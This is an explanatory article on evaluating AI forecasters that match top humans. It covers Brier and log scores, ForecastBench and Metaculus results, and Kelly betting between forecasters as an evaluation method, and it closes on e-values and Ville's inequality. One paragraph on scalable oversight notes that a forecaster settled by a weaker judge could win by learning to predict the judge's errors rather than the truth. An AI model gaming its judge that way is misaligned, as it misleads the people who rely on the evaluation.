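# Evaluating forecasters that outperform humans by having them bet against each other

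## Why forecasters that beat humans are hard to evaluate

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is. A forecaster is any person, model or system that gives such numbers before anyone knows the outcome, and a question resolves when someone declares its outcome. Researchers have graded forecasters against outcomes for decades, and people long ranked highest on questions about politics and world events. During 2026, AI systems roughly matched the best human forecasters. This makes new systems harder to evaluate, because the usual test has been to compare them with a skilled human. One alternative is to let forecasters bet against each other and see which ones gain wealth. This method doesn't need a human expert, but it does need outcomes, and much of the difficulty comes from that requirement.

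### Grading a probability

The modern practice owes much to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts held contradictory views of how the cold war was going. He collected checkable predictions from experts and waited to see whether they came true. According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), the experts did little better than chance. Tetlock later described a small group of people who were reliably good at forecasting, whom he called superforecasters. They have been the human standard ever since.

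Judging a forecaster requires waiting for many questions to resolve, because a single outcome can't prove a probability forecast wrong unless the forecast was exactly 0 or 1. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a government will fall by June, and the government survives. The forecaster can fairly answer that events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. Over many questions, though, about seven in ten of the events that a forecaster put at 70% should happen. Forecasters who meet this standard are well calibrated, but calibration alone doesn't require much skill. In a town where it rains three days in ten, anyone can be calibrated by announcing a 30% chance of rain every morning.

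Scoring rules give credit for calibration and also for telling the wet days from the dry ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not; lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened; it is never above zero, and higher is better. Here is how a forecaster would fare on three questions:

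| Stated probability | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | happened | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | ln 0.8 = −0.22 |
| 0.6 | did not happen | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | ln 0.4 = −0.92 |
| 0.1 | did not happen | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | ln 0.9 = −0.11 |
| Average | | 0.14 | −0.41 |

Someone who answered 0.5 every time would average a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.69, so this forecaster did better than that on both measures. The two rules treat confident mistakes differently. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. The log score is −4.6, and it falls without limit as the stated probability approaches zero.

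Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters gain nothing by reporting a probability they do not believe. The second term does not contain p, so it depends only on the question and skill cannot reduce it. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and about 0.01 for an event that is 99% certain. A perfect forecaster of coin tosses therefore scores 0.25, while a careless one who gives the sun a 90% chance of rising scores 0.01.

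This is why a raw score is weak evidence of ability. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that one can only match forecasters against each other. To get any sense of their absolute level, the comparison must include groups whose ability people already understand, such as members of the public or intelligence analysts. Superforecasters were the most useful such group while they were clearly ahead.

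### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

The best-known comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of AI forecasting. Its questions are only about future events, so, as the research group Epoch AI notes, the answers can't have been in any model's training data. Some questions come from prediction platforms ("market questions"), and a program generates the rest from series such as share prices and economic statistics ("dataset questions").

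AI systems matched superforecasters on the dataset questions in May. By July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast (the middle value of the group's answers to each question) on market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events. On the combined ranking, Cassi's system was still slightly behind, with a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it were equally accurate, a shortfall at least that large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. The Forecasting Research Institute reads the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. That seems right, although failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that none exists.

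The change came quickly. In January, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds had estimated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the best large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) trailed superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of progress. They projected that LLMs would reach parity in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

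Harford reports that by autumn the superforecasters scored 68.9 on ForecastBench's accuracy index and the best specialised AI scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and LLMs with no special tuning scored a little over 61. Even the best scores were far from the 100 that a perfect forecaster would get, while someone who always answered 50% would score 50. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% probability to each of a list of events that all happened would score 68.9. Each forecast would be off by 0.311, giving a Brier score of about 0.097.

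Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a stricter contest called FutureEval. A team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same season. The bots are automated forecasters, usually LLMs with tools for searching the news and combining several answers. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. A head-to-head score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The intervals below for 2024 and 2025 come from Metaculus's report on the second quarter of 2025, and the latest row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

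| Season | Bot team's score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 95% interval −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 95% interval −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 95% interval −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 95% interval −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 95% interval −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

The bots made no visible progress for a year, then nearly closed the gap. The summer difference was only 0.26 points, and results vary so much from question to question that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time.

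People still lead when everyone competes alone. Wilson found that Pros took the top four individual places in the summer season and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. This is probably partly because bots do better when their forecasts are pooled. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Pooling has limits, though, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Metaculus also cautions that individual places depend more on luck than team scores do, because having more entrants makes it more likely that someone is ranked in the wrong place.

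Luck matters even more in the Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal tournament of about fifty questions that both people and bots enter. In the spring 2026 Cup, people finished first and second, and a bot from the startup Preseen came third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, the best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, likens such results to exhibition matches. The turnover in the top ten supports this comparison. Earlier in the summer, Astral Codex Ten found that only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were still in the top ten, and that one Preseen bot had dropped to about fortieth.

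In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. The ForecastBench and FutureEval figures are stronger evidence that AI forecasters equal top humans than that they beat them.

### The objection from Good Judgment

Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters and sells their forecasts, disputes the ForecastBench result. Hatch sets out its objection in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*: the superforecasters and the models never answered the same questions. The superforecasters answered in 2024, while the newer models answer questions about 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute confirmed to Good Judgment that the two sets of questions don't overlap. Hatch wants a contest in which everyone has the same questions, start time, access to information and scoring rules,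 and has invited the leading AI companies to take part. None had accepted when Hatch wrote.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts in teams, and teams beat individuals in the trials the company cites. The company also considers some of the market questions too easy to look up (one asked whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup), and suspects that some systems rely on the market prices they can see.

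Bastani and colleagues came closest to answering this objection, before it was raised. They explain that ForecastBench uses difficulty-adjusted Brier scores, which are meant to allow comparison between forecasters who answered different questions. The adjustment is meant to estimate and remove the part of the score that depends on the question, as in the algebra above. When the two periods share no questions, the estimate has to rely on other forecasters or prices that link them, and each link adds error. The institute itself describes the comparison as a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

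The gap between 68.9 and 68.8 on the index is roughly 0.0006 Brier points, and a difficulty adjustment would have to be extremely precise to settle who is ahead by that margin. Good Judgment's objection therefore holds for the order of the top two. It has less force against the broader finding that AI has come close, because FutureEval uses shared questions and supports the same finding. Hatch replies that Metaculus Pros are not superforecasters. That is true, but they are strong professionals, and a year earlier they were beating the bots easily. *Not So Fast* cites the Pros' large winning margins as evidence for the human side, but those margins nearly disappeared in the two seasons of 2026.

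The company also cites its own superforecasters, who stayed at 100% for a rate cut before the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates. However, forecasting 100% instead of 90% for an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.01, and this was a single question.

### Two problems

If AI forecasters keep improving, every good one will beat the superforecasters, and even a perfectly fair match against humans will no longer help to rank them. But Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of the error is irreducible and people are already near the limit. If they are right, the best forecasters will all perform just short of that limit, and comparing them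 with humans will not help to rank them either.

One problem is how to compare forecasters when outcomes arrive on time but no human is good enough to serve as the reference. Betting suits this case well. Two forecasters who give different probabilities to the same event can bet at odds somewhere between them, and the outcome determines who pays. Whoever settles the bet only needs to check the result, such as an election result or a published inflation figure. They don't need to follow either forecaster's reasoning, and can be much worse at forecasting than both.

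Betting also removes the problem of differing question difficulty, because both sides of a bet face the same question at the same time. If the true probability is q, A reports a and B reports b, the difference between their expected Brier scores is (a − q)² − (b − q)². The term q(1 − q), which no forecaster controls, appears in both scores and cancels. But the result is purely relative, so if two bad forecasters bet against each other, one of them will probably still come out ahead.

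Open markets already test forecasters in roughly this way. One startup founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. No human expert had to certify that result, but profit is a poor measure of accuracy. An AI can scan hundreds of markets a week and bet on the mispriced ones, so its profit reflects how many markets it can cover and how quickly, as well as how good its probabilities are. A controlled contest in which each forecaster must take a position on every question comes closer to isolating accuracy.

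The other problem is that some outcomes can't be checked, or can't be checked soon enough to be useful. For Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One system gave 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but three forecasters can share a mistake, and a bet between them wouldn't settle for fourteen years. It might never settle cleanly because, as one of the systems noted, the country has no routine count of colds.

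Other questions have no observable answer at any date. Alexander gives the example of whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy. We can't observe how the economy would have done both with and without that victory. A forecaster can bet on how the economy will do if the Democrats win, with stakes returned if they lose. But voters may turn to the Democrats because the economy is already failing, so an accurate forecast can still be misleading about what the victory causes.

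Betting is trustworthy when bets are settled by an outcome that does not depend on anyone's opinion. It is harder to use here because a judge has to decide who won, and when the forecasters know more than any person does, the judge is weaker than the forecasters. Research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways weaker judges can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly, starts from the same problem. When such a judge settles a bet, the forecaster that better predicts the verdict wins the money. If the judge errs in a predictable direction, a forecaster that reports the truth will lose to one that has learned to predict those errors.

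## How two forecasts become a bet

Suppose a share pays $1 if the home team wins tonight's basketball game and nothing if it loses. Bob gives the home team an 80% chance, so the share is worth 80 cents to him. Alice gives it 50%, so the share is worth 50 cents to her. At any price in between, Bob expects to gain by buying and Alice expects to gain by selling. Their disagreement is enough to produce a bet, but it doesn't determine how many shares they trade or at what price. An evaluator has to set both by rule, because otherwise winnings would partly depend on nerve and skill at haggling.

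*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) shows how such rules can turn any pair of forecasts into a contest, using an example in which Bob and Alice have $50 each.

### How much to stake

The rule for the stake comes from information theory. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire before betting closes, but the wire is noisy and some of the tips are wrong. If 60% of the tips are right and bets pay even money, staking everything each time multiplies expected wealth by 1.2 per bet, the most any stake can achieve. But a single wrong tip ruins the gambler, and the chance of surviving twenty bets is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000.

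Kelly's gambler instead stakes the share of capital that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. When winnings go back into the next bet, wealth is a product of many factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and over many bets the average of that sum settles near its expected value. For a stake f on the 60% tips, the expected gain in log wealth is

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

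Wealth grows fastest at f = 0.2, by about 2% per bet. At f = 0.4 the growth is slightly negative, even though every bet is favourable. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, warns that Kelly betting is risky in practice because bettors who overestimate their advantage stake too much, and their growth falls quickly.

Kelly explained that the logarithm comes from reinvesting winnings, not from how much the gambler values money. A gambler who gets one new dollar to bet each week and cannot reinvest winnings should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

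Under the rule, a forecaster whose probability p is above the share price m stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth on the event. A forecaster whose probability is below the price stakes a fraction (m − p)/m against it. At 65 cents, Bob stakes 0.15/0.35 of his $50, which is $21.43, and Alice stakes 0.15/0.65 of hers, which is $11.54. Together, these stakes fully fund 32.97 shares, with Bob paying 65 cents for each share and Alice paying the remaining 35 cents.

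Kelly also found a simpler way to describe the same behaviour, which makes the rest of the mathematics easier. The gambler can ignore the odds and divide all the money among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Bob puts $40 on a home win and $10 on a loss. If the home team wins, each dollar on a win returns 1/0.65 dollars, so he ends with $61.54. If it loses, each dollar on a loss returns 1/0.35 dollars, so he ends with $28.57. He would end with the same amounts if he staked $21.43 on a home win and kept the rest. The equivalence holds only when the odds are fair. If a racetrack takes a cut, betting on both sides wastes money, and Kelly's gambler has to hold some cash back.

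### Where the price comes from

The proportional description also gives the price. Measure wealth so that everyone's money adds up to 1, and let forecaster i have wealth wᵢ and probability pᵢ. The total amount on the event is then the sum of wᵢpᵢ. If the event happens, the bettors divide the whole pool in proportion to what they put on it, so each dollar on the event returns 1 divided by that sum. A share that returns 1/m dollars per dollar has price m, and so

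m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The price is the average of the forecasters' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) derives this as the price at which buy and sell orders balance. Bob and Alice have equal wealth, so their price is 65%, halfway between 80% and 50%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that traders take the price as given and ignore their own effect on it. This is reasonable in a large market but less plausible in a bet between two parties, each of whom is half the market. In an evaluation, the organiser can avoid haggling by computing the price and stakes from the forecasters' stated probabilities. Forecasters may still have a reason to state probabilities that differ from their beliefs. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* describes a closed tournament of this kind whose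 score is not proper, although reporting almost honestly is an equilibrium under realistic conditions.

Once the outcome is known, each forecaster's wealth changes by a single factor:

new wealth = old wealth × (probability given to what happened) / (price of what happened).

If the home team loses, "what happened" is a loss, with a price of 35 cents. The possible results for Bob and Alice are:

| | Home team wins | Home team loses |
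|---|---|---|
| Bob (80%) | $50 × 0.80/0.65 = $61.54 | $50 × 0.20/0.35 = $28.57 |
| Alice (50%) | $50 × 0.50/0.65 = $38.46 | $50 × 0.50/0.35 = $71.43 |

Bob has $28.57 left after staking $21.43 of his $50 (Beuoy's text misprints the remainder as $21.53). Bob expects to finish with $54.95 on average according to his own probabilities, and Alice expects the same according to hers. These amounts add up to more than the $100 they have between them, so at least one of them is wrong.

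### Wealth and the log score

Suppose forecaster A gave probability a to what happened, and forecaster B gave it b. Both of their updates divide by the same price, so the price cancels in the ratio of their wealths:

(A's wealth / B's wealth) after = (A's wealth / B's wealth) before × a/b.

After a home win, Bob has 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as much money as Alice, which is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to that result. Over many questions, these ratios multiply. If forecasters A and B start with equal wealth, the logarithm of A's wealth divided by B's is the sum of ln a − ln b over all the questions, where a and b are the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome of each question. This sum is the difference between their total log scores.

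The forecaster who answered 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 in the earlier scoring example can serve as a test. Let it bet against someone who always says 50%, with $50 each:

| Forecast | Price | Outcome | a/b | Forecaster's wealth | Opponent's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.650 | happened | 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 | $61.54 | $38.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.562 | did not happen | 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 | $56.14 | $43.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.275 | did not happen | 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 | $69.73 | $30.27 |

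The final ratio is 1.6 × 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.304, and its logarithm is 0.83. The forecaster's log scores add up to −1.24 and the opponent's to −2.08, so the difference between them equals that logarithm, up to rounding. Asking the questions in another order would change the prices along the way but not the final wealth.

So if every forecaster answers the same questions once each, betting ranks them exactly as the log score does and adds no information, but the result is easier to read. Most people can grasp $70 of a shared $100 more easily than an average log score of −0.41 against −0.69. *Communicating the value of probabilistic forecasts with Weather Roulette* similarly expresses the skill of weather forecasts as an effective daily interest rate. In these terms, an advantage of 0.01 in average log score is 1% interest per question. Even that small an advantage, if it persisted for 500 questions,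 would leave one forecaster with nearly 150 times the other's wealth.

The ratio a/b is known in statistics as a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable one hypothesis made the outcome than another did. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) shows that the payoffs of any bet are likelihood ratios if the bet costs $1, never pays less than zero, and is fair according to some set of probabilities P. Multiplying the payoff for each outcome by P's probability for it gives numbers that are never negative and sum to 1. These numbers form a second set of probabilities, Q, so the payoff on each outcome is Q/P. An observer who knew the prices could therefore work out Bob's forecast from his payoffs. He gets $1.23 per dollar if the home team wins, at a price of 65 cents, so his forecast for a home win is 1.23 × 0.65, or about 0.8.

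Evaluating forecasters by betting means using the log score instead of the Brier score, and the two can rank forecasters differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory* (Roulston and Smith, 2002) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 25%. One model forecasts 5% and the other 47.5%. The 5% model is slightly closer and has the better expected Brier score. But the log score heavily penalizes treating a fairly common event as rare, so the 5% model's expected log score is worse by about 0.12, and it would steadily lose money to the other model.

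Under Kelly's rule, a forecaster who gives a probability of 0 or 1 stakes everything. Good Judgment's superforecasters put the chance of a Fed rate cut in September 2025 at 100%. If the Fed had left rates alone, they would have been eliminated from a contest using this rule, whatever their record on other questions. Organisers can prevent this by limiting the range of probabilities they accept. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

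Real gamblers often limit their risk by staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that this is the same as full Kelly betting with a probability closer to the market price. A bettor who stakes half the Kelly amount bets as if its probability were halfway between its own forecast and the price. If Bob and Alice did this, they would bet like forecasters who say 72.5% and 57.5%, and a home win would leave Bob with 1.26 times Alice's wealth instead of 1.6 times. Full Kelly stakes are the better choice for evaluating forecasters with imaginary money, because fractional stakes shrink the differences between them.

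### Wealth as credibility

Suppose someone believes that exactly one of several forecasters has the right probabilities, but doesn't know which. After an outcome, they can use Bayes' theorem to revise that belief: multiply each forecaster's prior probability of being the right one by the probability it gave to the outcome, then divide by the total so that the results sum to 1. The wealth update is the same calculation, with wealth shares as the priors and the price as the total. A forecaster's share of the money is then the probability that it is the right one. Bob's share starts at 50% and rises to 61.5% after a home win. An evaluator who has reasons to trust Alice more at the outset can give her a larger bankroll.

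Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 bettors who started with equal wealth and held fixed, randomly chosen opinions about how often an event would happen. After fifteen rounds in which the event happened ten times, the wealthiest bettors were those whose opinions were near two-thirds. The spread of wealth across opinions matched what a Bayesian would believe after starting with all frequencies equally likely and seeing the same fifteen results. The market price changed because wealth shifted to the bettors whose opinions fitted the evidence.

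No forecaster can own more than all the money, and this limits how far any of them can beat the price. A forecaster that starts with a share w of the money and beats the price by a total of D in log score ends with a share of w × eᴰ. This can't exceed 1, so D can't exceed ln(1/w). With 100 equally rich forecasters, the best can beat the price by at most 4.6 in total, however many questions they answer and whatever the outcomes are. The price therefore forecasts almost as well as the best participant, and nobody has to know in advance who that is.

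The Bayesian interpretation assumes that one of the forecasters is right. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) examines what happens when none is. It compares two models of a fair coin, one that gives heads a probability of 40% and one that gives it 60%. The models are equally wrong, so a reasonable observer would hope to end with a probability near 50% for each. But every head multiplies the ratio of the second model's probability to the first's by 1.5, and every tail divides it by 1.5, so a surplus of only twelve heads in 1,000 tosses pushes the second model above 99%. One model or the other ended above 99% in about 73% of runs. When the first model gave heads 42%, which is closer to the truth, the second still ended above 99% in about 15% of runs.

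This problem affects any contest between real forecasters, because they are always somewhat wrong. It should be less severe than for a model that repeats one mistake a thousand times, because real forecasters' errors usually differ from question to question. Still, a 99% share of the money means that the outcomes fitted one forecaster much better than the other, not that the forecaster's probabilities are 99% likely to be correct.

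### When forecasts change before the outcome

So far each forecaster has answered each question once, but in most tournaments forecasters revise their answers as news arrives. The organisers then have to combine each forecaster's answers to a question into one score. Metaculus averages scores over the lifetime of the question. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests AI agents on replayed world events, similarly uses a daily Brier-based score, so an agent scores higher if it makes an accurate forecast earlier.

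Beuoy objects that a plain average ignores the order of the forecasts. In the full example, Bob and Alice revise their probabilities of a home win at the start of each quarter. Bob gives 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and Alice gives 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. The home team wins. Each gave 80% twice and 50% twice, so they have the same average Brier score, 0.145, and the same average log score.

If they bet, they don't finish equal. At the start of each quarter they value their existing bets at the current price and trade until both hold what Kelly's rule recommends. The price is still the wealth-weighted average of the probabilities, but wealth now includes open bets, whose value depends on the price. Beuoy solves for both at once. If cᵢ is the cash that forecaster i would have left if the event failed, and sᵢ is the number of shares it holds (negative for a seller), then

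price = (sum of pᵢcᵢ) / (1 − sum of pᵢsᵢ),

again with total wealth equal to 1. When nobody holds any shares, this reduces to the earlier formula.

| Start of quarter | Bob | Alice | Price | Bob's wealth | Alice's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 65% | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | $45.05 | $54.95 |
| 3 | 50% | 80% | 66.5% | $45.05 | $54.95 |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% | $40.55 | $59.45 |

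Bob buys about 33 shares at 65 cents, changes his mind, and sells them at 50 cents, losing $4.95. In the third quarter he bets against the home team at 66.5 cents, then adopts Alice's view and closes the bet at 80 cents, losing another $4.50, for a total loss of $9.45. His forecasts consistently lagged Alice's, which the average scores did not show.

Bob and Alice agree by the fourth quarter, so they have closed all their bets, and Bob would be down $9.45 even if the home team had lost. This lets an evaluator see who is ahead before the question resolves, but it also means that the outcome can't make up for a mistaken revision. If Bob had been right at 80% and had wrongly moved to Alice's 50%, he would have paid her $4.95 and not won it back, whatever the result of the game. Betting with revisions therefore partly measures who first reaches the view that the forecasters later share, and that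 view can be mistaken.

### Beuoy's simulation

Beuoy simulated a game similar to volleyball to test whether betting identifies the better forecaster more often than average scores do. The first team to 100 points wins, with a lead of at least two, and Team A has the same chance of winning every point. One model uses that chance to compute the correct probability of victory after each point, while the other makes some mistake. Small errors have large effects in this game. When Team A is behind 10–15, a model that gives it a 50% chance of winning each point puts its chance of winning the game at 35.2%, while a model that gives it 53% per point puts it at 66.2%.

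Beuoy ran 10,000 games for each type of mistake and counted how often the correct model came out ahead on each measure.

| Correct model | Incorrect model | Betting | Average log score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% per point | 53% per point | 55.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| 53% per point | 50% per point | 76.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| 50% per point | overreacts to the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
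| 50% per point | drifts at random | 74.4% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

Betting does better in one of the first two rows and the average scores do better in the other, apparently because the average scores favour whichever model leaned towards the eventual winner. That is the correct model half the time in the first row and 80% of the time in the second, because a team with a 53% chance of each point wins about that share of its games. Averaged over both rows, betting picks the correct model 65.7% of the time and the average scores 65.2%, so the two methods perform almost equally well for a steady bias in a single game.

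The correct model's clear advantage is over models that change their forecasts without good reason. Such a model repeatedly buys at a high price and sells at a low one, and the correct model collects the difference. Part of this advantage appeared after 100 points, roughly halfway through a game, when the correct model held on average 58.2% of the wealth against the model that overreacts, but only 52.1% against the one with the 53% bias.

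Beuoy then ran the models through fifty games in a row, carrying each model's wealth from one game to the next. The correct and incorrect chances per point ranged from 45% to 55%, giving 110 pairings, each run 1,000 times. The table counts the pairings in which each method identified the correct model most often.

| Games played | Betting more accurate | Tie | Average scores more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
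| 1 | 50 | 14 | 46 |
| 5 | 98 | 1 | 11 |
| 25 | 76 | 31 | 3 |
| 50 | 61 | 47 | 2 |

The growing number of ties is expected, since every method is approaching perfect accuracy. Beuoy attributes betting's advantage to memory, because each game begins with the credibility earned in previous ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because a running total of log scores has the same memory, and with one forecast per game the two methods would agree exactly. The difference probably comes mostly from how each method weighs the hundred or more forecasts within a game. An average counts them all equally, including those from long stretches when nothing changes, while betting moves money only when the price changes. These results therefore support betting over simple averaging for forecasts that change often, but provide little evidence about one-off forecasts. One of the two models was also exactly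 right in every simulated game, which will never be true of real forecasters.

In some of Beuoy's examples from real sport, average scores and betting results rank the models differently. When the Seattle Seahawks beat the Philadelphia Eagles in December 2023, ESPN's model had better average log and Brier scores than the Open Source Football model because it had given Seattle a higher chance of winning for most of the game. But with 33 seconds left and Seattle four points behind, ESPN gave Seattle an 18.8% chance and Open Source Football gave it 29.4%. Seattle then scored a touchdown, and Open Source Football finished with 60.2% of the two models' combined wealth.

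A longer contest set Beuoy's own basketball model against one from the news site FiveThirtyEight over the 2023 NBA playoffs. After 84 games and more than 31,000 plays, the FiveThirtyEight model's share had risen from 50% to 63.8%. Much of that gain depended on one moment in a game between Boston and Miami. With a second left and Boston a point behind, FiveThirtyEight's model gave Boston a 19% chance and Beuoy's gave it 5%. Boston scored, and FiveThirtyEight's share jumped from 47% to 69%, more than its net gain over the whole playoffs.

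## What accumulated wealth proves

A lead in wealth can come from luck. In the three-question example above, a forecaster who started with $50 of the $100 total ended with $69.73 against an opponent who always said 50%, and three lucky answers could easily produce that lead. To treat a lead as evidence, an evaluator must know how often a forecaster with no advantage would get as far ahead. A simple bound on that frequency holds even if the evaluator checks the standings every day and stops when the result looks good. But the bound applies only to the exact claim that the bets test, and "A is no better than B" can mean several things.

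### Testing by betting

Shafer (2021), in *Testing by betting*, proposed that scientists report evidence as the result of a bet. A sceptic treats a claim that certain probabilities are correct as an offer to trade at those odds. The sceptic chooses a bet that can't lose more than its price and announces it before the outcome, since anyone can pick a winning bet afterwards. The factor by which the bet multiplies the money staked, which can be imaginary, measures the evidence against the claim. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

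One of Shafer's examples is a weather forecaster who decides on a whim each day whether to forecast the rainfall, the temperature or something else. A sceptic starts with $1 and each day buys a bet at the price implied by the forecaster's probabilities, never risking more than the money they have. If the sceptic has $1,000 after a year or two, that is convincing evidence against the forecaster, even if the sceptic didn't plan the bets in advance.

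A conventional significance test is an all-or-nothing bet. Testing at the 5% level is like paying $1 for a ticket that pays $20 if the data land in a region that has a 5% chance under the claim, and nothing otherwise. A p-value is less like a bet. If the p-value is 0.001, a ticket paying $1,000 would have won, but the analyst identified that ticket only after seeing the data. Shafer calls it cheating to pretend to have known the data in advance.

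The wealth ratio from the previous section is the return on a bet against B. Suppose B gives an event a 60% chance and A gives it 80%. A bettor who spends $1 at B's odds, split between the outcomes according to A's probabilities, gets 0.8/0.6 = $1.33 if the event happens and 0.2/0.4 = $0.50 if it doesn't. When A and B bet against each other, the ratio of A's wealth to B's changes by the same factors. If B's 60% is correct, the bettor's expected payout is 0.6 × 1.33 + 0.4 × 0.50 = $1, so the expected profit is zero.

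Statisticians call such a quantity an e-value. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis (the claim under test) is true. An e-process is a running record of evidence that is an e-value whenever one stops, as long as the decision to stop depends only on past events. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, warn that a list of e-values isn't automatically an e-process, because someone could stop at whichever value happens to be large. The wealth of a bettor who keeps reinvesting is an e-process if, under the null hypothesis, each new bet multiplies it by a factor whose expected value is at most one given everything seen so far.

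### Ville's inequality

Ville's inequality (1939) limits the chance that the sceptic gets rich by luck. If the null hypothesis is true and the sceptic starts with $1, the chance that their wealth ever reaches $1/α is at most α. For example, the chance is at most 5% for $20 and 1% for $100.

To prove the bound, suppose the sceptic plans to quit on reaching $20. Each bet before then multiplies the sceptic's wealth by an expected factor of at most one, and the wealth doesn't change afterwards, so expected wealth after any number of questions is still at most $1. Let c be the chance that the sceptic has reached $20 by that point. The sceptic has at least $20 in those cases and never has less than $0, so expected wealth is at least 20c. Therefore c is at most 1/20. This limit doesn't depend on the number of questions, so it holds for a contest of any length. It also covers reaching $20 at any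 point in the contest, so the evaluator's actual reason for stopping makes no difference.

The forecaster with $69.73 had 2.3 times its opponent's wealth. If 50% had been the correct probability every time, Ville's inequality would put the chance of a lead that large at no more than 1/2.3, or 43%. That limit is much too high to rule out luck, so three questions were far too few.

People used to p-values may find 20 a strict threshold. *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"* (Vovk, 2020) gives a more generous rule of thumb, adapted from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a p-value of 5% corresponds to an e-value of about 3.16 and a p-value of 1% to about 10. This helps judge how impressive a single result is, but it would be too lax for declaring winners, because Ville's inequality only limits the chance of wealth reaching 3.16 by luck to 32%.

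### Watching the scoreboard

Conventional tests assume that the analyst fixed the number of questions in advance. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated what happens when the analyst instead checks for significance along the way. Each run had 600 questions and two forecasters who gave random probabilities. The true chance of each event was halfway between the two forecasts, so the forecasters were equally good by the Brier score. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level should wrongly find one of them better about 5% of the time. When the analyst also looked after 150, 300 and 450 questions, and stopped at the first significant result, the error rate was 12%. Across simulations with one, three and five extra looks, it was as high as 15%. Larger samples didn't help, because the extra looks caused the additional errors.

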